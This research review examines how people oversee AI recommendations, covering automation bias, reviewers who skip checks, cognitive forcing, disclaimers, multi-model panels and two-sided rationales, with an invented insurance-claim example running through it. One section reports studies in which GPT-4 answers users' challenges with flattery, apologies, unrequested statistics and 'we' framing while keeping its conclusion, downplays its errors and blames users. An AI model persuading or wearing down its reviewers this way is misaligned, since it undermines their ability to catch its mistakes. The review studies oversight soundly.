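Records of deployed review can show how fast people worked and how often they overrode a system. Interviews, surveys and chat logs help explain what those records can't show, such as why people skipped a check or whether they thought they had made one. Most of the people in these studies were hiring, writing, advising clients or labelling news, and few had to confirm a formal recommendation that came with a rationale. Their testimony is more useful for explaining why people don't check than for estimating how much a model's text influenced them.

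### Recruiters who feel in charge

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters who had used generative AI in hiring. The interviews took place between September and December 2025 and lasted about an hour each. They messaged 560 people on LinkedIn, 19 of whom took part, and found the other three recruiters through personal contacts and referrals. To reduce memory errors, they encouraged recruiters to reconstruct their most recent hire.

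The recruiters overwhelmingly said that they controlled hiring decisions, but several described steps they did not check. One used her office's AI tool to screen applicants, compared it to a filter, and said she didn't need to double-check whom it removed. Another used an AI agent that approved 15% of applicants, and she sent those applicants to interview "almost blindly". She still felt in control because she was responsible for the result and the agent did only what she told it to.

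Surati and colleagues think this sense of control is partly mistaken, because AI, which they call an "invisible architect", shapes the decision before the recruiter makes it. Recruiters used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and to summarise interviews. One put AI summaries in the file for the hiring manager and said people very rarely went back to the transcript. A recruitment director complained that his team had used an AI-written rubric without noticing that the seventh item didn't belong.

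In the water claim, the equivalent would be a model-written summary of the file that leaves out the burst joint. A handler could weigh that summary carefully, decide to deny the claim without seeing any recommendation, and truthfully say that the decision was their own.

Surati and colleagues did not compare hiring with and without AI or check the summaries against the transcripts, so the interviews cannot show how much the tools changed who got hired. But the recruiters' admissions that they skipped checks deserve more weight than their claims of control. The researchers expected some recruiters to describe their use of AI as more proper than it was, and recruiters who wanted to look proper would be less likely to admit that they had approved something blindly.

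The recruiters were more suspicious of fluent writing when it came from applicants. Several treated a CV that matched the job description too neatly as a warning sign, and one called polished AI text "vapid". Others forwarded AI summaries with little editing. The recruiters may distrust polish mainly when the writer gains from it. If so, a rationale from their own employer's system would arouse less suspicion.

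### Reasons for not checking

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey of 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. It asked them why they did or did not examine AI output. They described 936 tasks in enough detail to analyse, and said they had thought critically during 555 of them (59%). Thinking critically could mean setting a clear goal, revising a prompt or checking the output.

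Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that AI could do the task. Each extra point was associated with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking (a coefficient of −0.69, and e^−0.69 ≈ 0.5). For someone with a 60% chance of reporting it, one more point would correspond to a chance of about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds.

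These correlations do not show that confidence in AI stops people from thinking. Some tasks are easy for AI and need little scrutiny, and a person who skipped a check may later report high confidence to justify it. The survey also did not assess the output, so it cannot measure overreliance.

The written answers are more informative about motives. The table shows how many of the 319 people mentioned each obstacle.

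| Obstacle to critical thinking | People who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| Had trouble improving the AI's response | 72 |
| Could not properly inspect the response, for example for lack of knowledge | 58 |
| Considered the task trivial | 55 |
| Lacked time | 44 |
| Used the AI only for a secondary purpose | 14 |
| Did not see checking as part of the job | 11 |

A sales representative with a daily quota reported having little time to think about the results and said they could be fired for missing the quota. Someone who wrote marketing campaigns left verification to another part of the team. That is reasonable if the others do check, but in a claims office with two review stages, each reviewer might assume that the other had opened the invoice.

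The most common reason people gave for thinking critically was fear of consequences, which 116 mentioned. One was a pharmacist who double-checked a professional document because mistakes might lead to suspension.

In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz also point to consequences, but they give trust a smaller role than the survey does. They studied "AI complacency", which they define as intentionally neglecting to validate AI output even when it contains systematic errors. According to their summary for SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, they ran six experiments with more than 1,300 participants, including 160 service workers. They concluded that the main cause was a lack of accountability for monitoring, rather than overconfidence in AI or a lack of technical skill. People were more likely to accept output blindly when they knew nobody would check their work.

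Both findings could be true if people name trust because it is the reason they are most aware of, or because it sounds better than admitting that nobody would have noticed if they hadn't checked. The difference between responsibility and accountability may also explain why the recruiter felt responsible but approved candidates almost blindly. She expected to answer for bad hires, but perhaps not for failing to examine the agent's choices.

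*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026), an article in the trade publication *American Banker*, reports growing concern about bored workers who miss mistakes because the AI is right most of the time. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance products to banks, surveyed 230 banking professionals that April. Asked about human risks in the use of AI, 34% named automation bias and 27% named misaligned incentives.

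These answers show what bankers fear but do not measure how many errors their reviewers miss. Reviewers could not report this number, because they cannot count mistakes they never noticed. But the concern is consistent with experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer.

### Questioning the model

A reviewer with doubts might ask the model to defend its answer. Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied such exchanges through chat logs, which don't rely on memory. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports that 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and categorised the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) gives the sample as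 244 consultants, so the 72 were probably those who tried to validate the model's answers.

When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more statistics and information to support it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* notes that users had not asked for much of this material and that it could overwhelm them. If they persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further questions, the replies used a wider mix of tactics, such as conspicuous calculations, repeated reasoning and the use of "we" to present the exchange as a partnership. GPT-4 sometimes apologised for an error while playing it down, or blamed the user for not supplying financial data.

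If a claims handler asked a model like this whether it was sure about the leak, they might get three more paragraphs about damp and corrosion. Those paragraphs could be accurate and still not mention the burst joint.

The logs are good evidence of what GPT-4 wrote, but weaker evidence of its effect on the consultants. Walsh reports the researchers' view that people accept the output because it persuades them or wears them down, but gives no count of consultants who changed their minds. Downes, a critic of the study, points out that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business task may not have had a correct answer. If several brands were defensible, sticking to a recommendation was not necessarily a mistake.

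Models can also change their answers too easily. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models switched to a challenger's answer 56.1% of the time overall when the challenge included a full rebuttal. They switched more often when the rebuttal contained more reasoning, but its length may have mattered more than its quality.

The kind of challenge may explain the contrast. Nearly all the challenges in those tests proposed a different answer, while many of the consultants asked for clarification or justification, which invites more argument for the original answer. Neither kind of challenge is a reliable check, and a handler would learn more from the invoice. Asking for reasons may produce a better defence of a wrong denial, and arguing for payment may persuade the model to reverse a correct one.

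### Annotators' reasons and their choices

Few studies record both what people decided and how they explained it. Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) recorded both in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, a study of 124 US crowd workers. Each worker read three short news extracts, labelled the politics of each as left, centre or right, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw a label and explanation from GPT-4o and answered again.

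The researchers compared the AI's labels with the political leaning that a media-rating site assigned to each publisher. Using the publisher's leaning is a convention that doesn't establish the correct label, since a left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral paragraph. The AI's label matched the publisher's leaning in about half of the 372 judgements.

| AI's label compared with publisher's rating | Agreed with AI before seeing its label | Agreed with AI afterwards | Rise in confidence |
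|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 67.9% | 76.1% | 0.46 |
| Different | 54.8% | 67.6% | 0.45 |

Participants' confidence rose by almost the same amount whether or not the AI matched the rating, and their agreement with the AI rose in both cases. Every participant saw a label and an explanation together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Rereading the extract could also have caused part of the rise in confidence.

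Longer explanations seem to have made participants more likely to adopt the AI's label. Half the participants saw one-sentence explanations of about 25 words, and the rest saw three points totalling about 54 words. When participants had first disagreed with the AI, they switched to its label 42% of the time after the longer text and 15% of the time after the shorter one. For some articles, the two versions came with different labels, but a similar difference in overall switching remained when Wang and colleagues excluded those articles.

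Participants also had to write why they agreed or disagreed with the AI. Their final label matched the AI's in about 267 judgements, but they expressed agreement with it in only 131 answers. In half of the answers, they did not react to the AI, and many of these answers just described the article. Participants said that the AI had helped them understand the news in only 13 answers, although they had changed 51 labels after seeing its output.

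An auditor who read only the reviewers' written answers would have underestimated how often the AI's output changed a decision. The reviewers were not necessarily hiding the AI's influence. Most had chosen the AI's label before they saw it, and someone who agrees with a label may naturally give reasons from the article.

### Where testimony and measurement agree

The reasons people give for not checking fit the experiments fairly well. Lee and colleagues' respondents said they lacked the time or knowledge to check, and participants in the maze and trivia experiments accepted more wrong answers when checking was laborious or they had no links to sources. The recruiters left transcripts unopened, much as people in the fact-checking experiment opened fewer documents when they had a written explanation.

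Reviewers' accounts of how AI influenced them match their behavior less well. The recruiters felt that AI did not make their decisions, but in the simulated hiring experiment some participants followed a biased AI even though they considered its recommendations poor or unimportant. The data analysts who repeated an agent's arguments as their own also seldom mentioned the agent. Even honest reviewers can misjudge this influence, because once they have read a rationale they cannot observe the decision they would have made without it.

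People's reports of how often they check may overstate their usual checking. Lee and colleagues asked participants about their actions because people find it hard to observe their own critical thinking. They also showed participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which made the question clearer but may have encouraged people to report it. Participants said that AI reduced the effort of evaluation for 55% of the tasks they rated on this point, but this could mean that AI made evaluation easier or that they did less of it. In the trivia research, people checked links far more often on a video call with a researcher than alone online, so what people do or say in front of an interviewer may also overstate how much they usually check.

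Even an accurate report of how often a reviewer checks doesn't show what share of errors she catches. For example, a hypothetical handler truthfully says that she opens the documents for 60% of her files, and doing so always reveals any error. Her queue of 1,000 files contains 50 wrong recommendations. If she chooses files at random, she will catch about 30 of the errors. If she opens only the files whose rationales look odd, and all 50 errors have sensible-looking rationales like the one in the water claim, she will catch none.

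## Trials of measures meant to make reviewers check

Several measures aim to make reviewers examine a file even when its rationale looks sensible. An office can ask reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation, warn them that the model makes mistakes, show them several models' opinions, hide the rationale, or train them. Any of these measures might lower acceptance of wrong recommendations, either by making reviewers more sceptical of every recommendation or by improving their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

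### Scepticism and discrimination

The catch rate rises either way, so it can't show which has happened. In this invented example, an office again decides 1,000 cases, and the model is right in 900. Reviewers catch the same number of errors under both measures.

| Invented example, 1,000 cases | Before | More scepticism | Better discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance when right | 90% | 75% | 90% |
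| Acceptance when wrong | 65% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong recommendations caught (of 100) | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 900) | 90 | 225 | 90 |
| Right outcomes | 845 | 725 | 860 |

The sceptical reviewers catch 15 more errors but reject 135 more right recommendations. This is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong recommendations shows whether reviewers have become more sceptical or better at telling the two apart. It stays at 25 percentage points if they are only more sceptical and grows to 40 if they discriminate better.

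### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick judgement so that the person has to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 US online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and listed substitutes, with figures for how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

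Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people who saw the suggestion immediately agreed with it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under forcing. Forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, still below the 49% for people who answered the same questions without AI.

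Overall accuracy in choosing that ingredient hardly changed, at 56% without forcing and 57% with it. These averages imply that participants accepted about 72% of the model's correct suggestions without forcing and 67% with it. Their acceptance of wrong suggestions fell by more, so forcing seems to have helped them somewhat to tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. But if a model were right more than about 79% of the time, the same changes would produce fewer right answers in total. The 79% figure is rough because it comes from rounded averages.

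The three forcing designs did not differ measurably, so this experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than a delay. Buçinca and colleagues concluded that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. Acceptance of wrong AI suggestions fell from 77% to 57% in that group and from 50% to 37% among the rest, where the fall could be due to chance. But when the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient much more often with forcing than without it, so the benefit may have been more equal than the conclusion suggests.

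Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing made automation bias worse in some studies.

The most direct test of having reviewers decide before seeing the AI's answer did not support the measure. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%. Half the participants saw the AI's label before listening. The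 others listened and gave their own answer, then saw the label and could change their answer.

In the last block, the physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's label first. The AI was wrong on every recording in that block, so these figures are also catch rates, and the rates of acceptance when wrong were 48% and 35%. With 24 physicians in each group and widely varying scores, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way, so the trial is better evidence that deciding first failed to help than that it did harm.

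The physicians who decided first answered about as well on their own in every block, but once the AI's accuracy fell, their final answers were worse than their first ones because they gave up correct answers. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance that covers this problem, since it requires people to tell right advice from wrong and to act on the difference. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their own first answers fell even though their accuracy did not. Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline without prompting.

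The AI gave only a label, with no rationale, and its performance collapsed much faster than it would in most failures at work. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, which may have confused people.

A trial with a language model also found no clear benefit from deciding first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the model's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show how often physicians accepted wrong advice. Physicians who decided first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw the model's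 analysis first. Excluding physicians who had not followed the instructions raised the time for deciding first to 723 seconds.

The model's answers also depended on whether it or the physician went first. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% when the model did. Everett and colleagues suspect that the model anchored on what the physician had written. If a claims handler typed "gradual leak, deny" and then asked the model for its view, its agreement would be little evidence that the denial was right. An office that makes handlers decide first should generate the model's recommendation beforehand and hide it until they have decided.

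In the dermatology experiments, final accuracy was also about the same whether people decided before or after seeing the model's answer. Deciding first may make people read the evidence, but they still have to trust their own answer when it differs from the model's.

### Disclaimers and highlighted doubt

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three measures in a trial with 400 US participants. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The ordinary version of the advice gave an answer and reasons for it, like a one-sided rationale. Half the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

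One group also saw a disclaimer telling them to verify the information. Another saw pink and red highlighting on words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw the reasons without a stated answer. The table covers logic questions where the participant initially disagreed with the model.

| Version of the advice | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
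| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| No stated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting mostly made people more sceptical of all advice, right or wrong. Acceptance fell by 14 points for right advice and 18 for wrong advice. One reason may be that the colours marked improbable wording rather than doubtful claims. A model can give "damp" and "moisture" similar probabilities while giving a high probability to the false claim that the pipe leaked slowly.

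The disclaimer did better, because acceptance fell by 12 points when the model was wrong and did not fall when it was right. Bo and colleagues measured appropriate reliance as the ratio of acceptance when the model was right to acceptance when it was wrong, and only the disclaimer improved this ratio significantly (p = .04).

That ratio can be misleading because it also rises when people just become more sceptical. In the invented office, scepticism raises the ratio from 1.38 to 1.5, although the reviewers are no better at telling good recommendations from bad. Scepticism alone can't explain the disclaimer's wider gap, but that result comes from two logic questions, and the disclaimer did not clearly improve the ratio for the jars. Final accuracy on the logic questions also did not differ measurably between the groups.

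The disclaimer added almost no time, whereas people spent significantly longer on highlighted advice. But a reviewer who sees the same disclaimer on every file will probably stop reading it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and their participants saw the disclaimer only four times.

### Several AI opinions in place of one

A second or third model might expose a mistake that the first one made. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested this in a Japanese-language online experiment. Each of the 260 participants made 50 predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater wanted to see their partner again. Each AI was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote a rationale from the main factors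 behind each prediction.

Three AIs led to better decisions than one on two of the tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Five AIs brought no further improvement, and the number of AIs did not significantly affect accuracy on the reoffending task.

Whether the AIs agreed with each other mattered more. The next table covers participants who saw three AIs and first disagreed with the majority of them. It shows how often they dropped a wrong answer to follow correct advice, and how often they dropped a correct answer to follow wrong advice.

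| Task | Right advice: all three agreed | Right advice: two against one | Wrong advice: all three agreed | Wrong advice: two against one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

Unanimous advice was more persuasive whether or not it was right. In the reoffending and dating tasks, unanimity raised acceptance of wrong advice by 33 points and of right advice by 22 or 23. The figures for wrong advice are less certain because unanimous mistakes were rarer.

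Following a unanimous panel more readily still made sense on average because, unlike in the used-car experiment, agreement among the AIs meant they were more likely to be right. But when all three were wrong together, participants had little protection against the error.

When one of five AIs dissented, people were markedly less likely to switch to the majority's view on the reoffending and dating tasks. When the AIs split three to two, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and some participants said disagreement confused them. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not measurably change how often people followed them.

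Tsuchiya and Baba do not report how long people took with different numbers of AIs, but participants had to read each rationale in turn. An office could avoid this extra reading by comparing the models' recommendations before a reviewer sees them, and giving extra time only to files on which they differ. The water claim would get that time only if at least one model had read the plumber's invoice correctly, because three models that all relied on the word "corrosion" would all recommend denial.

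### Hiding the rationale or the answer

An office could also remove the rationale, or show it only when a reviewer asks. The recommendation would still influence reviewers. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors who saw a wrong label with no explanation gave a wrong answer 66% of the time, and crowd workers did so 76% of the time. People who saw no AI suggestion did significantly better on the same questions. At MIT Solve, the recommendation alone accounted for nearly all of the rise in agreement.

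Hiding the rationale may lead people to read more of the evidence, as it did in the fact-checking experiment, though their decisions there were no better. But hiding part of an explanation can remove something useful. According to *AI Watchdog*, people who saw part of an AI's solution accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and people who saw the full solution accepted the fewest. Showing the full solution suits tasks where it exposes the error, but a one-sided rationale for denying a claim seldom does that.

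There is little evidence on rationales that appear only on request. In the meal experiment, clicking the button revealed both the suggestion and its explanation, so the experiment did not test showing the recommendation while hiding only the rationale. Whether reviewers request a rationale also depends on their motives. The loan officers in Chan's experiment looked at the risk ratings but often avoided the explanation.

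Bo and colleagues gave people the reasons for an answer but left out the answer itself. On the logic questions, this seemed to make people slightly better at telling good advice from bad. On the jar-estimation task, where people had to finish the calculation themselves, the share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and towards bad advice from 85% to 57%. This is close to a general scepticism of advice, whether good or bad. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first estimate. The method may not work for insurance claims, because a handler who reads that the policy excludes gradual leakage and that the plumber noted corrosion will guess "deny" without any effort.

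Asking reviewers a question might work better than leaving out the model's answer. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that questions written to make people reason about a model's answer can help them spot flawed claims. For the water claim, the screen could ask which document shows where the water came from. The handler couldn't answer from a rationale that mentions only stains and corrosion, and would have to open the invoice. Showing the source beside the rationale would make the check quicker, and links to sources improved discrimination in the trivia experiment.

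### Training and accountability

Training does not fully protect people from being misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

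Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the flawed advice affected only the three cases that contained it, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the model, although they didn't have to.

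The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have prevented an even larger loss. The trial also can't show whether training makes physicians more sceptical of good advice. A better trial would assign the training at random and give both groups the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations. Until someone runs one, employers have little basis for treating a completed course as proof that their reviewers will catch errors.

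Giving reviewers a stake in avoiding mistakes has more direct support. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested how people reacted to wrong advice with and without money at stake. People who could choose whether to see advice asked for it much less often when money was at stake. In a further experiment, 853 people could not choose whether they saw advice. Among those who saw it, people with money at stake answered correctly more often and were more willing to say that they did not know. Without advice, having money at stake did not improve correctness.

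People with money at stake rejected wrong advice more often, which fits the cost-of-checking theory and Le and Kunz's finding on accountability. But because all the advice was wrong, the experiments can't show whether these people were better at telling right advice from wrong or would have rejected more right advice too. A bonus for correct answers is also simpler than accountability at work, where managers seldom know the correct answer and may punish a slow reviewer more reliably than a careless one.

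Saying "I don't know" is useful only if the workflow allows it, and the claims handler has no way to pass a doubtful file to a colleague. If handlers had a button for this, higher stakes might lead them to use it too freely, which would leave their colleagues with more files to review.

### What a high-volume queue allows

The time a measure adds has to be weighed against the time a reviewer already spends. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, deciding before seeing the model's answer added about a minute to cases that took more than ten. The same extra minute would triple the time for a claims handler who spends half a minute on a file. If the handler needed four minutes to find the right document for each file, deciding first on forty files a day would add 2 hours and 40 minutes. Without that time, the handler would enter a hurried guess and then agree with the model.

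Disclaimers are quick enough to read in any queue, but reviewers who see hundreds a week are likely to stop noticing them. An enforced 30-second delay would add twenty minutes a day for forty files, and reviewers could wait it out without opening the invoice. Asking a question about the decisive document is more promising because the answer leaves evidence of a check, though answering would take minutes per file if the document is hard to find. Showing the relevant page of the invoice on the same screen would cut that time.

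High-volume offices can use the more demanding measures selectively. Buçinca and colleagues proposed forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. An insurer could choose files where several models disagree, or where a wrong denial would do serious harm, and give handlers time to reach their own decision on those first. It should add some files at random, since the models would not disagree if they all made the same mistake. At four minutes each, four such files a day would take 16 minutes.

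Individual reviewers also have trouble noticing when a model has started to fail, and most of the physicians in the heart-sound trial did not notice. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share the task of detecting failures because they can track patterns across many cases. Similarly, an insurer could notice a sudden rise in water-damage denials that no handler would see in forty files.

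Having reviewers decide every case before they see the model's answer, or read several full rationales, suits work that already allows ten minutes or more per case, such as a difficult diagnosis or a disability appeal. Even then, reviewers need the authority to keep their own answer and a reason to believe it might be better than the model's.

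## Models that argue against their own recommendations

The reviewer approved the denial in the water claim because the rationale argued only for denial. An insurer could also have a model write the case against each recommendation and show the reviewer both. In the two experiments closest to testing this, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they read both sides, but also fewer right ones. Based on those results, two-sided rationales produce more right outcomes only if the model is wrong in at least about 40% of cases. They may still be worth using where accepting a wrong recommendation does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

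### The procedure on one claim file

A model first reads the file, recommends an outcome and gives its reasons. The same model, or a second one, then gets the file and the recommendation and writes the strongest case it can for the other outcome. The reviewer sees the recommendation with both texts and decides. For the water claim, the screen might show this:

| Case for denying the claim | Case for paying the claim |
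|---|---|
| The policy excludes gradual leakage. The plumber noted corrosion, and the staining in the photographs fits long exposure to damp. | The plumber's invoice says that the corrosion was on a disused pipe and that the joint under the sink had burst. The policy covers a sudden escape of water. |

The handler now knows which document to open and what to look for in it. The case for paying is useful because it names a fact the handler can check, so it doesn't have to be eloquent.

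If the denial had been right, the same instruction should have produced only a weak case for paying, perhaps that the householder remembers a bang but no document mentions a burst. The method works only if the case against a right recommendation usually looks weaker than the case against a wrong one. Otherwise, reviewers will doubt every recommendation a little more without getting better at finding the errors.

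Two other designs use opposing arguments. A devil's advocate challenges a group, usually by arguing against the view it is settling on, and there may be no AI recommendation. "Evaluative AI", which Tim Miller proposed in 2023, gives people evidence for and against each option but recommends none of them. Warren and colleagues class evaluative AI with cognitive forcing because both are meant to make people weigh the evidence themselves. An insurer that wants a proposed outcome for every file could get one from two-sided review but not from evaluative AI.

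### Fact-checking with both sides

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 online workers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. Other workers had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as misleading as possible. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was given ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

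Each group had 16 people. One group read ChatGPT's verdict with a one-sided explanation. Another read one paragraph arguing that the claim was true and one arguing that it was false. A third read ten passages, similar to what a search engine might return.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Verdict with one-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
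| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Ten passages | 79% | 54% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The two-sided text raised accuracy by 21 points compared with the one-sided explanation where ChatGPT was wrong, and lowered it by 14 points where ChatGPT was right. Both changes were statistically significant. Since ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, these results imply that people who read the two-sided text judged about 69% of claims correctly overall. Si and colleagues report 74% for people who read the one-sided explanation and 73% for people given the passages.

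People who read the two-sided explanations therefore did no better than people who read the sources. Reading the sources took longer, at 2.5 minutes per claim compared with 1.0 for the one-sided explanation. Reading the passages together with the explanation took 2.7 minutes and did not significantly reduce overreliance. This suggests that putting documents beside a one-sided rationale may not reduce overreliance in an office either, although ten long passages are harder to use than one page of an invoice.

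Readers who saw arguments for both sides did not see ChatGPT's verdict, so the experiment changed two things at once. Some of their lower accuracy on the claims ChatGPT got right may come from not seeing the verdict rather than from reading a counterargument. A handler would see the recommendation as well as both arguments, and might rely on it more.

Readers reported going by which side seemed more convincing in 41.8% of their answers. In another 26.9%, they reported that the two texts supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes declared a claim true when told to argue that it was false, and some of its arguments against claims were plainly faulty. For example, it argued against the correct claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons by stating that Neptune has 14 and calling this a contradiction.

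Other false cases gave no such clue. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. The supporting text ranked him third and the opposing text ranked him fifth. Both read well, and a participant without the passages could only guess.

### Exam problems too hard to check

Palod and colleagues came closer to the full procedure because they showed participants the AI's answer as well as the arguments for and against it. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but could not solve the problem themselves, so they chose participants who had finished high school and problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Each participant judged whether eight answers were right, with 25 cents at stake on each judgement. Four of the answers were wrong.

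DeepSeek-R1 had answered the problems, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the explanations. The one-sided explanations had up to 250 words in favour of the answer, and the two-sided ones added up to 250 words against it. Other participants saw the answer alone, R1's full reasoning trace, or a summary of that trace.

| What participants saw | Acceptance when right | Acceptance when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
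| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 21 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Summary of trace | 65% | 52% | 13 points |

These rates follow from one set of results in the paper, and a second set differs by about a point. The two-sided explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and of right answers by 7, compared with the one-sided explanation. Most of the change was therefore general scepticism, though readers also got slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The two-sided explanation compares more favourably with the bare answer, since its readers accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than readers who saw only the answer.

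With only about 25 people in each group, the statistical support is modest. In the main analysis, which allows for differences between people and between problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.7 times as high for one-sided readers as for two-sided readers (p = .017). A simpler estimate of the same difference has a margin of error that includes zero. The two groups did not differ measurably in acceptance of right answers (p = .114) or in overall accuracy (p = .464).

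People who read two-sided rationales were more accurate than people who saw only the answer (p = .032). They also accepted fewer wrong answers, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .156). Palod and colleagues ran twelve tests comparing the two-sided group with the other groups on accuracy and acceptance, and two were significant. With that many tests, chance could easily produce one significant result.

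The paper concludes that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong, but its figures for the full reasoning trace seem to conflict with this. People who read the trace and people who read two-sided explanations were both 60.4% accurate, and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was the same in both groups. Trace readers accepted more answers of both kinds. If more than about half of a model's answers were right, the trace would therefore lead to more correct judgements than the two-sided text.

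Participants also reported how well they knew each problem. When they did not know how to solve it, two-sided readers judged 56.7% of answers correctly and one-sided readers 51.2%. When they said they knew the solution immediately, the order reversed, with 61.5% for two-sided readers, 76.9% for one-sided readers and 80.0% for people who saw only the answer. Few judgements involved a solution that participants said they knew immediately, so the reversal may be noise. If it is real, a counterargument could lead an experienced handler to abandon a correct view of the file.

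### When two-sided text gives more right outcomes

On the figures from Palod and colleagues, replacing one-sided with two-sided text gains 11 right outcomes for every 100 wrong recommendations and loses 7 for every 100 right ones. With p again as the share of recommendations that are right, it helps overall only if

11(1 − p) > 7p,

which means that p must be below 11/18, or about 61%. The second set of results in the paper puts the limit nearer 64%. The figures from Si and colleagues give almost the same answer, 21/(21 + 14), or 60%.

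The table applies the same rates to 1,000 invented cases.

| Share of recommendations that are right | Right outcomes, one-sided | Right outcomes, two-sided | Extra errors caught | Extra right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 585 | 605 | 55 | 35 |
| 90% | 717 | 665 | 11 | 63 |
| 98% | 743 | 677 | 2 | 69 |

An office whose model is right 90% of the time would lose 52 right outcomes. But if accepting a wrong recommendation does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the two-sided text does less harm overall when

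k > 7p / 11(1 − p).

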